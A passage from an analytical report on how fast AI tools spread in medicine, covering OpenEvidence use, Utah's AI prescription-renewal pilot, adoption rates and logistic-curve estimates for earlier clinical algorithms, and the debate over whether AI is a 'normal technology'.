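Chatbots for medical questions spread faster still, because clinicians can sign up on their own. The best record comes from the logs of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study covered 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent 270 million queries. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment, and clinicians often asked about conditions outside their specialty.

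Logs are better evidence than surveys because they don't depend on memory, but they count users and questions instead of patients. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors a year, so even if clinicians had sent all 270 million queries in the past 12 months, each about a different visit, the queries would cover only about a quarter of visits. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the study, said there is still little information on how this use affects patients, although hundreds of thousands of clinicians have already consulted the service.

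Some of this use happens without an employer's approval, and its extent is unclear. The AMA's survey did not measure it, but found that 42 per cent of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when the tool came from their own institution, and 71 per cent when it did not. The concern is reasonable because a hospital's contract with a supplier normally sets out what the supplier may do with patient data, and a doctor who pastes a case into a personal chatbot account has no such contract. Few doctors have clear rules for using AI, according to Doximity's announcement of its November survey, so many may not know whether their employer allows it.

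Patients also use chatbots for health questions, but the AMA's survey includes only doctors' guesses about how many do. Thirty per cent of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, yet only 8 per cent said that most told them so, and 29 per cent had never had a patient mention it. Sixty-eight per cent were happy for patients to ask AI about medications and side effects at least sometimes, but nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret a pathology result.

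### Prescriptions renewed without a doctor

In all of these cases a clinician still signs the note or makes the decision. Utah has gone further with a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions, announced on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so the state used its "regulatory sandbox", a programme that can set aside rules for a company testing new technology.

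The system, made by Doctronic, can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't prescribe a new drug, and the list excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. A patient confirms being in Utah, picks the medicine, answers questions about symptoms and other drugs, and pays $4. The software checks for warning signs and drug interactions. If it finds any, it passes the patient to a doctor; otherwise it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days (Medical Economics, 2026). When a reporter tried it for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the bot turned down the request and sent the reporter to a video call.

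Doctors check the first 250 prescription renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it will then sample 10 per cent at random. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor, and the company sends the state monthly reports. Accounts differ on whether the 250 and the 1,000 apply to the whole pilot or to each group of medicines, which greatly affects how soon the AI works alone.

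Perrone reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), that doctors were still reviewing every order. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives figures that journalists obtained from the state, which has about 3.5 million people. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If the thresholds apply to each group of medicines, at most one group could have had the 1,250 requests needed to pass both stages.

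Doctronic initially relied on its own finding that its AI matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time, and later gave a figure of 97 per cent and no adverse events. Utah is only now checking the results, with ten volunteer clinicians. They have flagged 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds, which is about 2 per cent even if they reviewed nearly 600. The autonomous eye exam, by contrast, went through a trial with 900 patients before the FDA allowed its sale. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), another version of Perrone's report, adds that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

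Supporters of Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot reasonably argue that refills are routine and that many patients struggle to get them. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* mentions shortages of doctors in rural areas, and the law professor Michelle Mello considers the safeguards meaningful. Patients who go without a blood pressure drug because they can't get an appointment also face risks.

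The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family doctor, says that when he sees patients after six months, their condition has often changed. Several drugs on the list also need regular blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefit of requiring access to patients' records against how much other prescribers usually know when they renew a drug.

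It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and require private arbitration of disputes. In the AMA's survey, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory steps that would make doctors more likely to adopt AI. The pilot was due to run for 12 months, and the company already plans to expand to other states.

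## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Utah's prescription pilot is less than a year old, so it is too early to measure its lag, but eight older tools have longer records. In the table, "not by" marks a censored entry, meaning the tool had not reached the milestone by the time given, and "about" marks an estimate from the nearest counts.

| Tool | First validation | Clearance | Payment | 10% of use | 50% of use | Unit counted | Did outcomes improve? |
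|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD liver score, US | 2001 | Not needed | Not needed | 2002 | 2002 | Patients on the waiting list | Probably: fewer deaths while waiting |
| Ottawa ankle rules | 1993 | Not needed | None | Unknown | By 2001 in Canada and Britain; not by 2001 in the US | Doctors reporting regular use | Fewer X-rays in a Canadian study |
| Mammography CAD, US | By 1998 | 1998 | 2001 | About 2002 | About 2005 | Medicare screening mammograms | No |
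| Epic sepsis model, US | 2019 | Not needed | None | Unknown, but by 2025 | Not by August 2025 | Hospitals | Unknown |
| AI eye exam, US | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | Not by end of 2025 | Not by end of 2025 | Patients with diabetes | Yes: more patients examined |
| Stroke software, England | Unknown | Unknown | No fee per scan | About 2021 | 2023 or 2024 | Patients with clot strokes | Slightly more thrombectomies, similar disability |
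| Chest-scan software, England | Unknown | Before purchase | 2023 grant | About late 2024 | Not by July 2026 | Chest X-rays | No faster diagnosis |
| AI scribes, US | Unknown | Not needed | None | Unknown | Probably not by mid-2025 | Visits | Less burnout; patients' health unmeasured |

Several entries would change if adoption were measured differently. Counting hospitals instead of patients, stroke software reached the halfway mark in about 2022. By July 2026, chest-scan software had reached half of England's trusts but only a third of X-rays. The sepsis model was in roughly a quarter of American hospitals in 2025, but only Epic's customers can use it. Epic had about 41 per cent of the inpatient market. If its share of hospitals was similar, about 60 per cent of the hospitals that could use the model did.

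The gap between the share of sites that adopt a technology and the share of cases in which they use it can be much wider. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, cite a national audit of telehealth (care at a distance) in Norway. Three-quarters of hospitals had adopted it in principle, but in 2013 fewer than 1 per cent of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties used it.

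### Comparing speeds with a logistic curve

The tools started in different years and from different levels of use, so comparing how fast they spread requires a common measure. New practices often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the reluctant are left. The logistic curve is the simplest formula for this S-shaped pattern.

If p is the share of eligible cases in which people use a tool, then p/(1−p) is the odds of use. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 per cent and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year. That amount is the growth rate, r:

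r = [ln(p₂/(1−p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1−p₁))] / years between the two counts

Going from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds by 81, so it takes ln(81)/r years, or 4.39/r.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that computer-aided detection was used in just under 5 per cent of screening mammograms in 2001 and 74 per cent of Medicare's in 2008. The log odds of use rose from −2.94 to 1.05 over those seven years, or 0.57 a year. On a logistic curve with that growth rate, use takes 7.7 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, a log-odds increase of 4.39.

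The next table applies the same calculation to other counts. Doctors' AI use appears twice because the AMA's 81 per cent for 2026 includes doctors who answered "unsure".

| What is counted | First count | Last count | Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read with CAD | 5% (2001) | 74% (2008) | 0.57 | 7.7 |
| US hospitals with electronic records | 9.4% (2008) | 83.8% (2015) | 0.56 | 7.9 |
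| English stroke hospitals with stroke software | 5% (2020) | 77% (2023) | 1.40 | 3.1 |
| US doctors using AI, unsure included | 38% (2023) | 81% (2026) | 0.79 | 5.6 |
| US doctors using AI, unsure excluded | 38% (2023) | 72% (2026) | 0.59 | 7.5 |
| US patients with diabetes given the AI eye exam | 0.0580% (2021) | 0.0586% (2023) | 0.005 | More than 800 |

CAD and electronic records spread at almost the same rate, and federal money paid for both. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because the definition of an electronic record changed in 2014.

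The 800-year estimate for the eye exam is not credible, because the formula assumes that a tool has taken off and will eventually be used everywhere, and neither may be true of the eye exam. Use of stroke software may also level off well below 90 per cent of patients, since doctors at the English evaluation hospitals used it for only 54 per cent of those with clot strokes.

Even CAD's growth rate fell, from about 1.0 a year between 2001 and 2003, just after Medicare started paying for it, to about 0.4 a year between 2003 and 2008. A forecaster who fitted the curve in 2003 would have expected CAD use to rise from 10 to 90 per cent in four and a half years.

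The 10-to-90 time also leaves out the wait before 10 per cent. In the commercial claims that Zhang and colleagues studied, AI services grew from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, a rate of 0.61 a year, which is slightly faster than CAD. But 6,939 services among 16 million patients is only about 0.04 per cent. At that rate, use would take nine years to reach 10 per cent and another seven to reach 90. The wait would be shorter if measured among eligible patients, because the starting share is higher. Even so, a tool whose use is growing quickly from a very small base can be a decade away from routine use.

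### Doctors are not mammograms

The growth rates for doctors' AI use and for CAD look comparable, but the CAD figure is the share of mammograms read with CAD, while the AMA's is the share of doctors who use AI for at least one of 17 listed tasks. If ten doctors see 100 patients each, and eight of them use AI for five patients each, then 80 per cent of the doctors use AI, but only 4 per cent of the patients are affected.

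Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors named an average of 2.3 uses for AI in 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023. That is about 14 per cent of the tasks on the list, up from 7 per cent of a slightly shorter list. The share could never reach 100 per cent because many tasks don't apply to every doctor, but doctors have clearly taken up AI for far fewer tasks than one might infer from the headline figure.

With CAD, the share of doctors using the tool was close to the share of cases it was used in. Lehman and colleagues studied 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, and the typical one used it for 93 per cent of mammograms. Doctors with a scribe have to decide at each visit whether to turn it on, and in the UCLA trial they turned it on for about a third of visits.

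Counting the doctors who were unsure also affects whether adoption seems to be speeding up. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reports 66 per cent adoption for 2024, which includes 18 per cent who were unsure. With them included, the annual growth rate fell from about 0.9 before the 2024 survey to 0.7 after it, but without them it rose from 0.3 to 0.9. The 2023 survey offered no "unsure" option, so neither series is fully comparable across years.

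### The two parts of a base rate

A base rate for clinical algorithms needs to include both the chance that a tool ever reaches routine use and the time it takes if it does. Studies of successful tools provide only the time.

Forecasts based only on models that were eventually validated can be misleading. Arshi and colleagues followed the models from 109 papers, and the original team or other researchers later validated those from 18 of them, after a median of three years. A forecast based on those 18 alone would be that a new model will be validated in about three years. Across all 109 papers, the chance of validation is 13 per cent within five years and 16 per cent within ten.

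No one has followed a full set of tools as far as routine use, so the chance of reaching it has to be estimated from earlier steps. Between 16 and 50 per cent of the 109 papers led to some clinical use, often at a handful of sites. Guidelines or expert consensus statements mentioned the models from nine papers and recommended those from four. A model can spread without a guideline, as Epic's did, but probably only a few per cent of published papers lead to national use.

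Wu and colleagues found 16 AI uses with US billing codes, and none is known to have reached routine use by mid-2023. But CAD took about four years from its first Medicare payment to reach routine use, and only one of the 16, coronary flow analysis, had been billable for that long. The short record is therefore weak evidence about whether the others will become routine.

A tool is much more likely to reach routine use once a national body has decided to adopt it. Every American transplant centre switched to MELD, and stroke software reached all of England's stroke hospitals. Forecasters still have to define which decisions count, because Medicare also agreed to pay for the AI eye exam, which has not spread as widely.

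The tools that reached routine use did so fairly quickly. MELD took one year from validation, and CAD took seven from clearance. The ankle rules took at most eight years from validation in Canada and Britain.

The two parts combine by multiplication. Suppose that half of the tools that ever reach routine use do so within seven years of clearance, as CAD did. The chance that a newly cleared tool is in routine use after seven years then depends on its chance of ever getting there:

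| Chance of ever reaching routine use | Chance of reaching it within seven years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 40% |

A forecaster who had studied only successes would predict 50 per cent in every row. That would be modestly wrong for a tool that a national health service has already bought, but could be wrong by a factor of 20 for one that has only just been cleared.

### Payment, mandates and other explanations

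Payment per use was neither necessary nor sufficient for these tools to spread. Medicare's fee was enough to spread CAD, but the AI eye exam reached very few patients despite a permanent code and a national rate. MELD, the sepsis model, scribes and England's stroke software all spread with no fee per use.

The size of the fee doesn't explain much either. Three of the billing codes Wu and colleagues studied took effect on the same day in January 2021. The median private price was $693 for coronary plaque analysis, $372 for liver MRI analysis and $128 for the diabetic eye exam, but the eye exam had more than twice as many claims as the other two combined. Diabetes is common, so the eye exam had more possible patients. The amount the clinic keeps after covering the cost of the work is a better guide. It was large for CAD and small for the eye exam.

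A mandate was the fastest route, but only because the transplant network controls the ranking. Weaker forms of official support did less. Doctors in Norway hardly used telehealth despite a strong policy push. In Arshi and colleagues' survey, models that appeared in guidelines or reviews were no more likely to be in clinical use (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.19 to 4.00), although the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. NICE, which advises England's health service on what to use, has recommended coronary flow software for some heart scans, according to *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*. Such advice gives a tool a place in the care pathway, but a doctor still has to order it.

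An existing distribution channel helps a tool get installed, as Epic's record system did for the sepsis model, but it does not ensure that clinicians use the tool. At Vanderbilt, clinicians who all got an AI scribe on the same day were using it for only a fifth of their notes two and a half months later.

Regulation probably explains why some tools arrive with so little evidence better than it explains how fast they spread. Tools that need no clearance have a head start, and the sepsis model, scribes and chatbots all spread before anyone had tested them well. But the ankle rules needed no clearance either, and most American doctors who knew them didn't use them regularly. The FDA decided on the first CAD system in six months, yet the system took seven more years to reach routine use.

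The amount of extra work a tool creates, and who has to do it, best fits the differences in how quickly the tools were adopted. MELD needed only blood tests that hospitals already ran. CAD required a second look from the radiologist. Scribes take work away from doctors, which is why doctors ask for them. The eye exam gives a clinic assistant several new tasks.

Greenhalgh and colleagues studied two programs that helped families organise a relative's care. A small company built the first for care organisations to hand out free, and at the start it didn't expect anyone to need training or support. Fewer than five families ever actively used it. A carers' charity developed the other with families, advertised it by post and ran a helpdesk. By 2017 more than 1,000 families were using it, although it cost £2.99. The two programs differed in other ways too, but the one with people to help its users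 did far better.

It is harder to tell whether a tool spreads faster when a clinician stays in charge. The eye exam, the only autonomous diagnostic tool in the table, is also the slowest. MELD is a partial counterexample, since the ranking follows the score whether or not the surgeon agrees with it. Doctors may distrust an eye exam result that no colleague has checked, but the exam is also the only one of the eight tools that needs a new camera in an ordinary clinic, and the cases can't separate these two explanations. Fear of blame is an unlikely cause, because the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the result, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The same article cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. Spread over that many, the roughly 38,000 exams up to mid-2023 would come to about 16 a year per clinic, although the clinic count may be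 more recent.

### Complexity and the NASSS framework

These explanations overlap, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Greenhalgh and colleagues built the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) to weigh them together. They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six technology programmes in British health and social care for up to three years, with 165 interviews and more than 400 hours of observation.

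The NASSS framework has seven domains, and a programme can be simple, complicated or complex in each. A complicated domain has many parts, while a complex one has parts that change unpredictably and can't be handled separately. Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, while those that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became mainstream.

CAD and the AI eye exam make a useful comparison because Medicare paid for both. The ratings below roughly apply the framework's criteria.

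| Domain | Mammography CAD | AI eye exam |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Simple: well understood | Complicated: diabetes is more common among poorer people, who find it harder to get care |
| Technology | Complicated at first: films needed scanning | Complicated: needs a camera and usable photographs |
| Value | Complicated: profitable, but doubtful benefit | Complicated: clear benefit, but little profit for a small clinic |
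| Staff and patients | Simple: a second look | Complicated: assistants learn to photograph eyes |
| Organisation | Simple: no new routine | Complicated: staff find patients, take pictures and arrange referrals |
| Wider context | Simple: Medicare pays | Simple: permanent code and guideline support |
| Adaptation over time | Simple: little needed | Unclear |

The eye exam is complicated in five of the framework's domains and complex in none. The framework would therefore predict slow progress rather than failure, which fits the record so far.

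The framework also helps explain why the same technology can succeed in one place and fail in another. One of the six programmes offered Skype consultations at a large British hospital trust. The trust's services for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery came to hold about 20 per cent of follow-up appointments by video. The clinic for pregnant women with diabetes abandoned video. Its patients usually saw several clinicians from different departments, their pregnancies were high-risk, and they kept their own paper notes, so the doctor on the screen didn't have them.

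NASSS has limits as a forecasting tool. It gives no rates or dates, and anyone who rates a tool after the fact already knows the outcome. Greenhalgh and colleagues said that it needed more testing. Of the patient-facing technologies they studied, only pendant alarms, which older people wear to call for help, were in widespread use, so the framework rests mostly on programmes that struggled. It is also mainly a guide to whether a tool will spread, rather than whether it will help patients. CAD rates well on most domains but did not help the women it was used on.

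### Good evidence and fast uptake rarely go together

In these cases, the strength of a tool's evidence is at best weakly linked to how fast it spread. The ankle rules and the eye exam have better evidence than almost anything else in the table, yet both were slow to spread in the US, while the sepsis model spread before it had an independent test. The evidence for the eye exam includes the randomised trial in young people, and *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* describes children's clinics where the exam raised the share of patients screened from 49 to 95 per cent.

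In Arshi and colleagues' direct comparison, externally validated models had 2.7 times the odds of being in clinical use, but the interval ran from 0.40 to 22, which is compatible with a strong positive effect, no effect or a negative one. Reported accuracy was no higher for the models in use either, with a median c-statistic of 0.75 compared with 0.80 for the whole sample, though only seven of the 17 papers reported one. Older models were more often in use, perhaps because adoption takes time, but that result could also be due to chance.

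MELD is the main exception. The transplant network had to defend its ranking to every hospital and patient on the list, so it had a strong reason to choose a validated score. Most buyers have less reason to wait for validation. A hospital can find out within weeks what a tool costs and whether the staff like it, but finding out whether patients do better takes far longer. For CAD, the first large test in ordinary practice came almost nine years after clearance.

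## The argument that medicine shows how slowly AI spreads, and the replies

People who expect AI to change society slowly often point to medicine. The best-known version of their argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects, but they think those effects will take decades even if the technology itself improves quickly.

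### The steps of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people tend to treat as one. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption and diffusion follow. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the last part into early adoption and adaptation, and gave each stage its own measure. The last column of the table applies the stages to an AI scribe.

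| Stage | Narayanan's example | Measure | For an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | A model that can summarise a conversation |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps people | A scribe connected to the patient record |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | A doctor switches it on |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | A clinic changes its staffing and appointments |

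A new model can raise benchmark scores overnight while the clinic's appointments stay the same.

According to the argument, safety also slows adoption because a complex model may face conditions that nobody tested. Institutions therefore limit its use where mistakes could do serious harm, and regulators such as the FDA require this caution. Products improve through use, so restricting use slows their improvement. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand the practice only as far as safety allowed.

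Narayanan and Kapoor argue, mainly from the history of electricity, that organisations also change slowly where nobody's safety is at stake. They conclude that diffusion takes decades and will stay slow in high-stakes work. They call this their median expectation and put no probability on it.

### What the high-stakes examples measure

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on high-stakes work comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting such things as crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems use regression, a decades-old technique, with a small set of hand-picked facts. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the design behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the spread of AI in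 these fields lags decades behind innovation.

The list shows which methods institutions use, not how long a tool takes to spread. The same passage describes these applications as having proliferated, so institutions did adopt algorithms and mostly chose simple ones. Caution probably explains part of that choice. The American transplant network, for example, adopted MELD 3.0, a short formula, after researchers had published a competing machine-learning model. But a simple model can also stay in use because the complex one predicts hardly any better, in which case the delay does little harm.

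Epic's sepsis model is a poor example for the argument that AI spreads slowly in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and they blame errors that are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs. The model did fail, but it was a form of logistic regression, the simple kind of model that they say cautious institutions prefer. It also spread quickly, without FDA review or an independent test, so the limit they describe on how fast AI spreads did not apply.

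Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nurses may ignore a score their hospital has installed. That is a fair point about diffusion, but it would mean the tool spreads slowly because it isn't useful enough, which has little to do with safety. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. The sepsis model is good evidence that hospitals should test tools before installing them, as they prescribe, but poor evidence that hospitals will.

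They also write that more empirical work on these lags and the reasons for them would help. Among the medical cases, MELD reached routine use a year after its validation paper and mammography CAD about seven years after clearance, while the AI eye exam was still rare after more than seven years. These lags vary too widely to support a general rule that high-stakes uses take decades.

### Later clarifications

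In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long chain of steps separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that people can act at many points along it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so in their view neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. This makes the thesis more robust but harder to test. They acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

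The guide also warns that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap in the American Medical Association's survey. Most doctors used AI by 2024, but often for mundane work such as transcription, and only about 12 per cent used it to help with diagnosis.

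That reading has proved partly right. By 2026 doctors' use of AI for diagnosis had grown only modestly, but far more doctors were using it to look up research and standards of care. A doctor who looks up a treatment this way may not report using AI for diagnosis, yet the answer can change the patient's treatment.

In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) suggested that uptake may also be low because people who deploy AI without much success know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. His team measured reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, an employer can give it those and have people do the rest. If it fails at random, someone has to check all its work. Across about two years of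 models from three companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and being deployed where the stakes are high. Utah's prescription pilot is consistent with this, since it automates a high-stakes task but handles only renewals for a fixed list of drugs.

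### Low value or friction

If Narayanan is right about reliability, uptake in medicine may have been slow partly because hospitals rightly passed over tools that weren't worth having. In that case, a much better AI would spread much faster, and the adoption records of earlier tools would be a poor guide. But if the tools were good and the institutions were slow, a better AI would meet the same delays.

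The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses humans, favours the first explanation. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from 2025, calls sepsis predictors and tools for predicting reoffending relics of the 2010s, when narrow predictors were among the few kinds of AI that seemed useful. To use one, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay a vendor, hire experts to connect the software and train its doctors. Almost anyone can use a language model, so millions of people chose to, often against company policy.

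This account misdescribes the sepsis model, which hospitals could switch on in software they already had. But it is right that the older tools were narrow and that some brought patients little or no benefit. In the medical cases, low value only partly explains slow uptake. A tool's value to patients predicted its spread poorly, and less well than its value to the people who had to use it.

More capable software should therefore speed up uptake where people avoid a tool because it works poorly. Nurses would have more reason to act on sepsis alerts if most were correct. Doctors might turn on a better scribe for more than a third of visits. The eye exam's software already finds most disease, and even a perfect version would need somebody to take the photographs.

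### Could AI do its own installation?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, argues in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that a general system might also make its own adoption easier. A company that bought computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. An AI able to do most office work could provide all of these itself, starting the day after the customer signs, and could train the staff. Even so, Alexander gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of office jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them.

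England's chest-scan programme is a good test because researchers recorded what took time. AI could plausibly have done much of the paperwork and the work of connecting systems. The main problem was that staff were too busy, so extra labour of any kind would have helped.

Other delays, such as legal challenges and committees that rarely met, had nothing to do with labour. An AI can prepare a committee's papers in a minute, but that doesn't make the committee meet sooner. The objection is therefore partly right, though nobody recorded the hours in enough detail to calculate how much of the 17 to 24 months AI would have saved.

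Alexander thinks regulation is the best argument for a long delay and accounts for almost all of the chance of a wait beyond ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat regulation as a main cause of delay. The medical cases cast some doubt on both views, because the long waits for assistive tools and narrow autonomous ones mostly came after the regulator had finished. That may not hold for an AI that practises medicine, which would also need changes to licensing law.

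### Going around the hospital

Slow adoption by a cautious majority may not matter if enough other people move faster. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative. To show that errors don't put people off, it cites the chatbot Grok, which kept millions of users after an untested update in 2025 led it to call itself "MechaHitler". It also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and notes that patients on Reddit advise each other to skip the doctor.

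The 76 per cent is hard to accept as a national figure, since the American Medical Association found that 12 per cent of doctors used AI for diagnosis at about the same time. The two figures must measure different things, or at least one must come from an unusual sample. But the rapid growth of OpenEvidence, which no hospital had to approve, supports the general claim. On advice, the medical evidence settles this objection in the critics' favour.

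A patient can ask a chatbot about chest pain but can't order a CT scan or write a prescription, because the law reserves those acts for licensed people. A new firm can bypass the hospital to provide treatment only where a state allows it, as Utah has allowed Doctronic to do. That pilot is too new and too small to show how fast such services could grow, but so far firms have been much slower to bypass the hospital for prescriptions than for advice.

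Liability also slows adoption. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard look at India* (2025) argues that technologies stall when individuals have to bear the uncertainty and the blame, and that projects remain pilots until the institution takes responsibility. This fits the American Medical Association's survey, in which doctors said they wanted clear liability rules. But liability is only part of the explanation, because the eye exam is still rare although its maker accepts liability, and doctors consult chatbots even though they remain answerable for the decision.

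Good evidence also takes time to gather. Narayanan points out that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Even very capable AI can't remove some of that wait. For example, a trial that counts cancers appearing between two rounds of screening has to last until the second round is due. But this slows adoption only where somebody demands the evidence. Regulators demand it for drugs, but most hospitals using Epic's records adopted AI scribes before the first randomised trials of them appeared.

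### Electricity and the reorganisation of work

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical analogy is electricity, which they take from the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed it saw no great gain in efficiency until they redesigned the factory around the production line, which required new buildings, a different organisation of work, more autonomy for workers, and new ways of hiring and training. Each industry had to find the right arrangement by experiment.

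In this story, low value and friction are the same problem seen at different times. Electric power was worth little to a factory laid out for something else until its layout changed, when it became worth a great deal. An owner who declined it early on judged its value to that factory correctly.

Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI is at an early stage of adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. AI scribes look similar, in that doctors who used them saw hardly any more patients, which suggests that clinics kept their schedules much as they were.

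Narayanan explains why speeding up one task may do so little. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest going on deciding what to build and on taking responsibility for the result. If a task takes a share s of the total time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job takes

(1 − s) + s/k

of the time it took before. With s at one third and k at 10, that is 0.67 + 0.03, or 0.70. Coding ten times as fast therefore finishes the whole job only 30 per cent sooner.

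The English trial of chest X-ray software is a more extreme case. Without the software, waiting for the radiologist's report took up only about 4 per cent of the median wait for a lung cancer diagnosis, so instant reports would shorten the wait by at most about that much. To save more time, a hospital would have to change how it books scans, clinics and specialist meetings. The medical evidence is strongest on this point, because the trial measured the whole path to diagnosis and found that only the first step got faster.

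Critics object to comparing AI with electricity. A blogger writing as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI is closer to search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The essay also argues that AI may need a category of its own, because earlier technologies complemented human thinking while AI imitates it. Slow adoption is also evidence about institutions more than about the technology they are adopting.

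The first objection is reasonable for advice and drafting, where doctors took up AI at about the speed the comparison predicts. It is weaker for care that needs several departments to act. The 40 years don't carry over in either case, because a hospital can install software without putting up a new building. The point about institutions is correct, but forecasting when hospitals will change requires knowing how slow they are. The essay concedes most of this. On whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, it judges Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong".

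### Where medical history runs out

The remaining disagreement is about what AI will become. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. The answer largely determines whether one should expect any jobs to be left. The adoption record of risk scores and scan readers is not evidence either way, because none of these tools came close to covering that range.

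The history of medicine also offers little evidence about AI misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, noting that radiologists' employment and pay are still rising, but doubts that its dangers are normal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply that their argument about misuse never depended on slow diffusion, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

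The two camps agree on much about the near future. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both say that AI will remain a normal technology, and spread fairly gradually, until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything. They also agree that even in 2029 AI may be too unreliable for settings that demand high assurance, which would include much of hospital care. Both accept that the normal-technology view would have failed if strong AGI arrived and entered use within the decade.

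Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build such a system in the laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from work in the real world. On that view, slow adoption by hospitals would also slow the technology's development. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects the decisive progress to happen inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated and already use their newest models in their own research.

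## Making a forecast from these rates

The usual way to turn such a record into a prediction is reference class forecasting, which estimates how a new case will turn out from how similar past cases did. It comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that forecasters go wrong mainly by settling on a single best guess and ignoring how widely past results varied. They called looking at past results first "taking an outside view".

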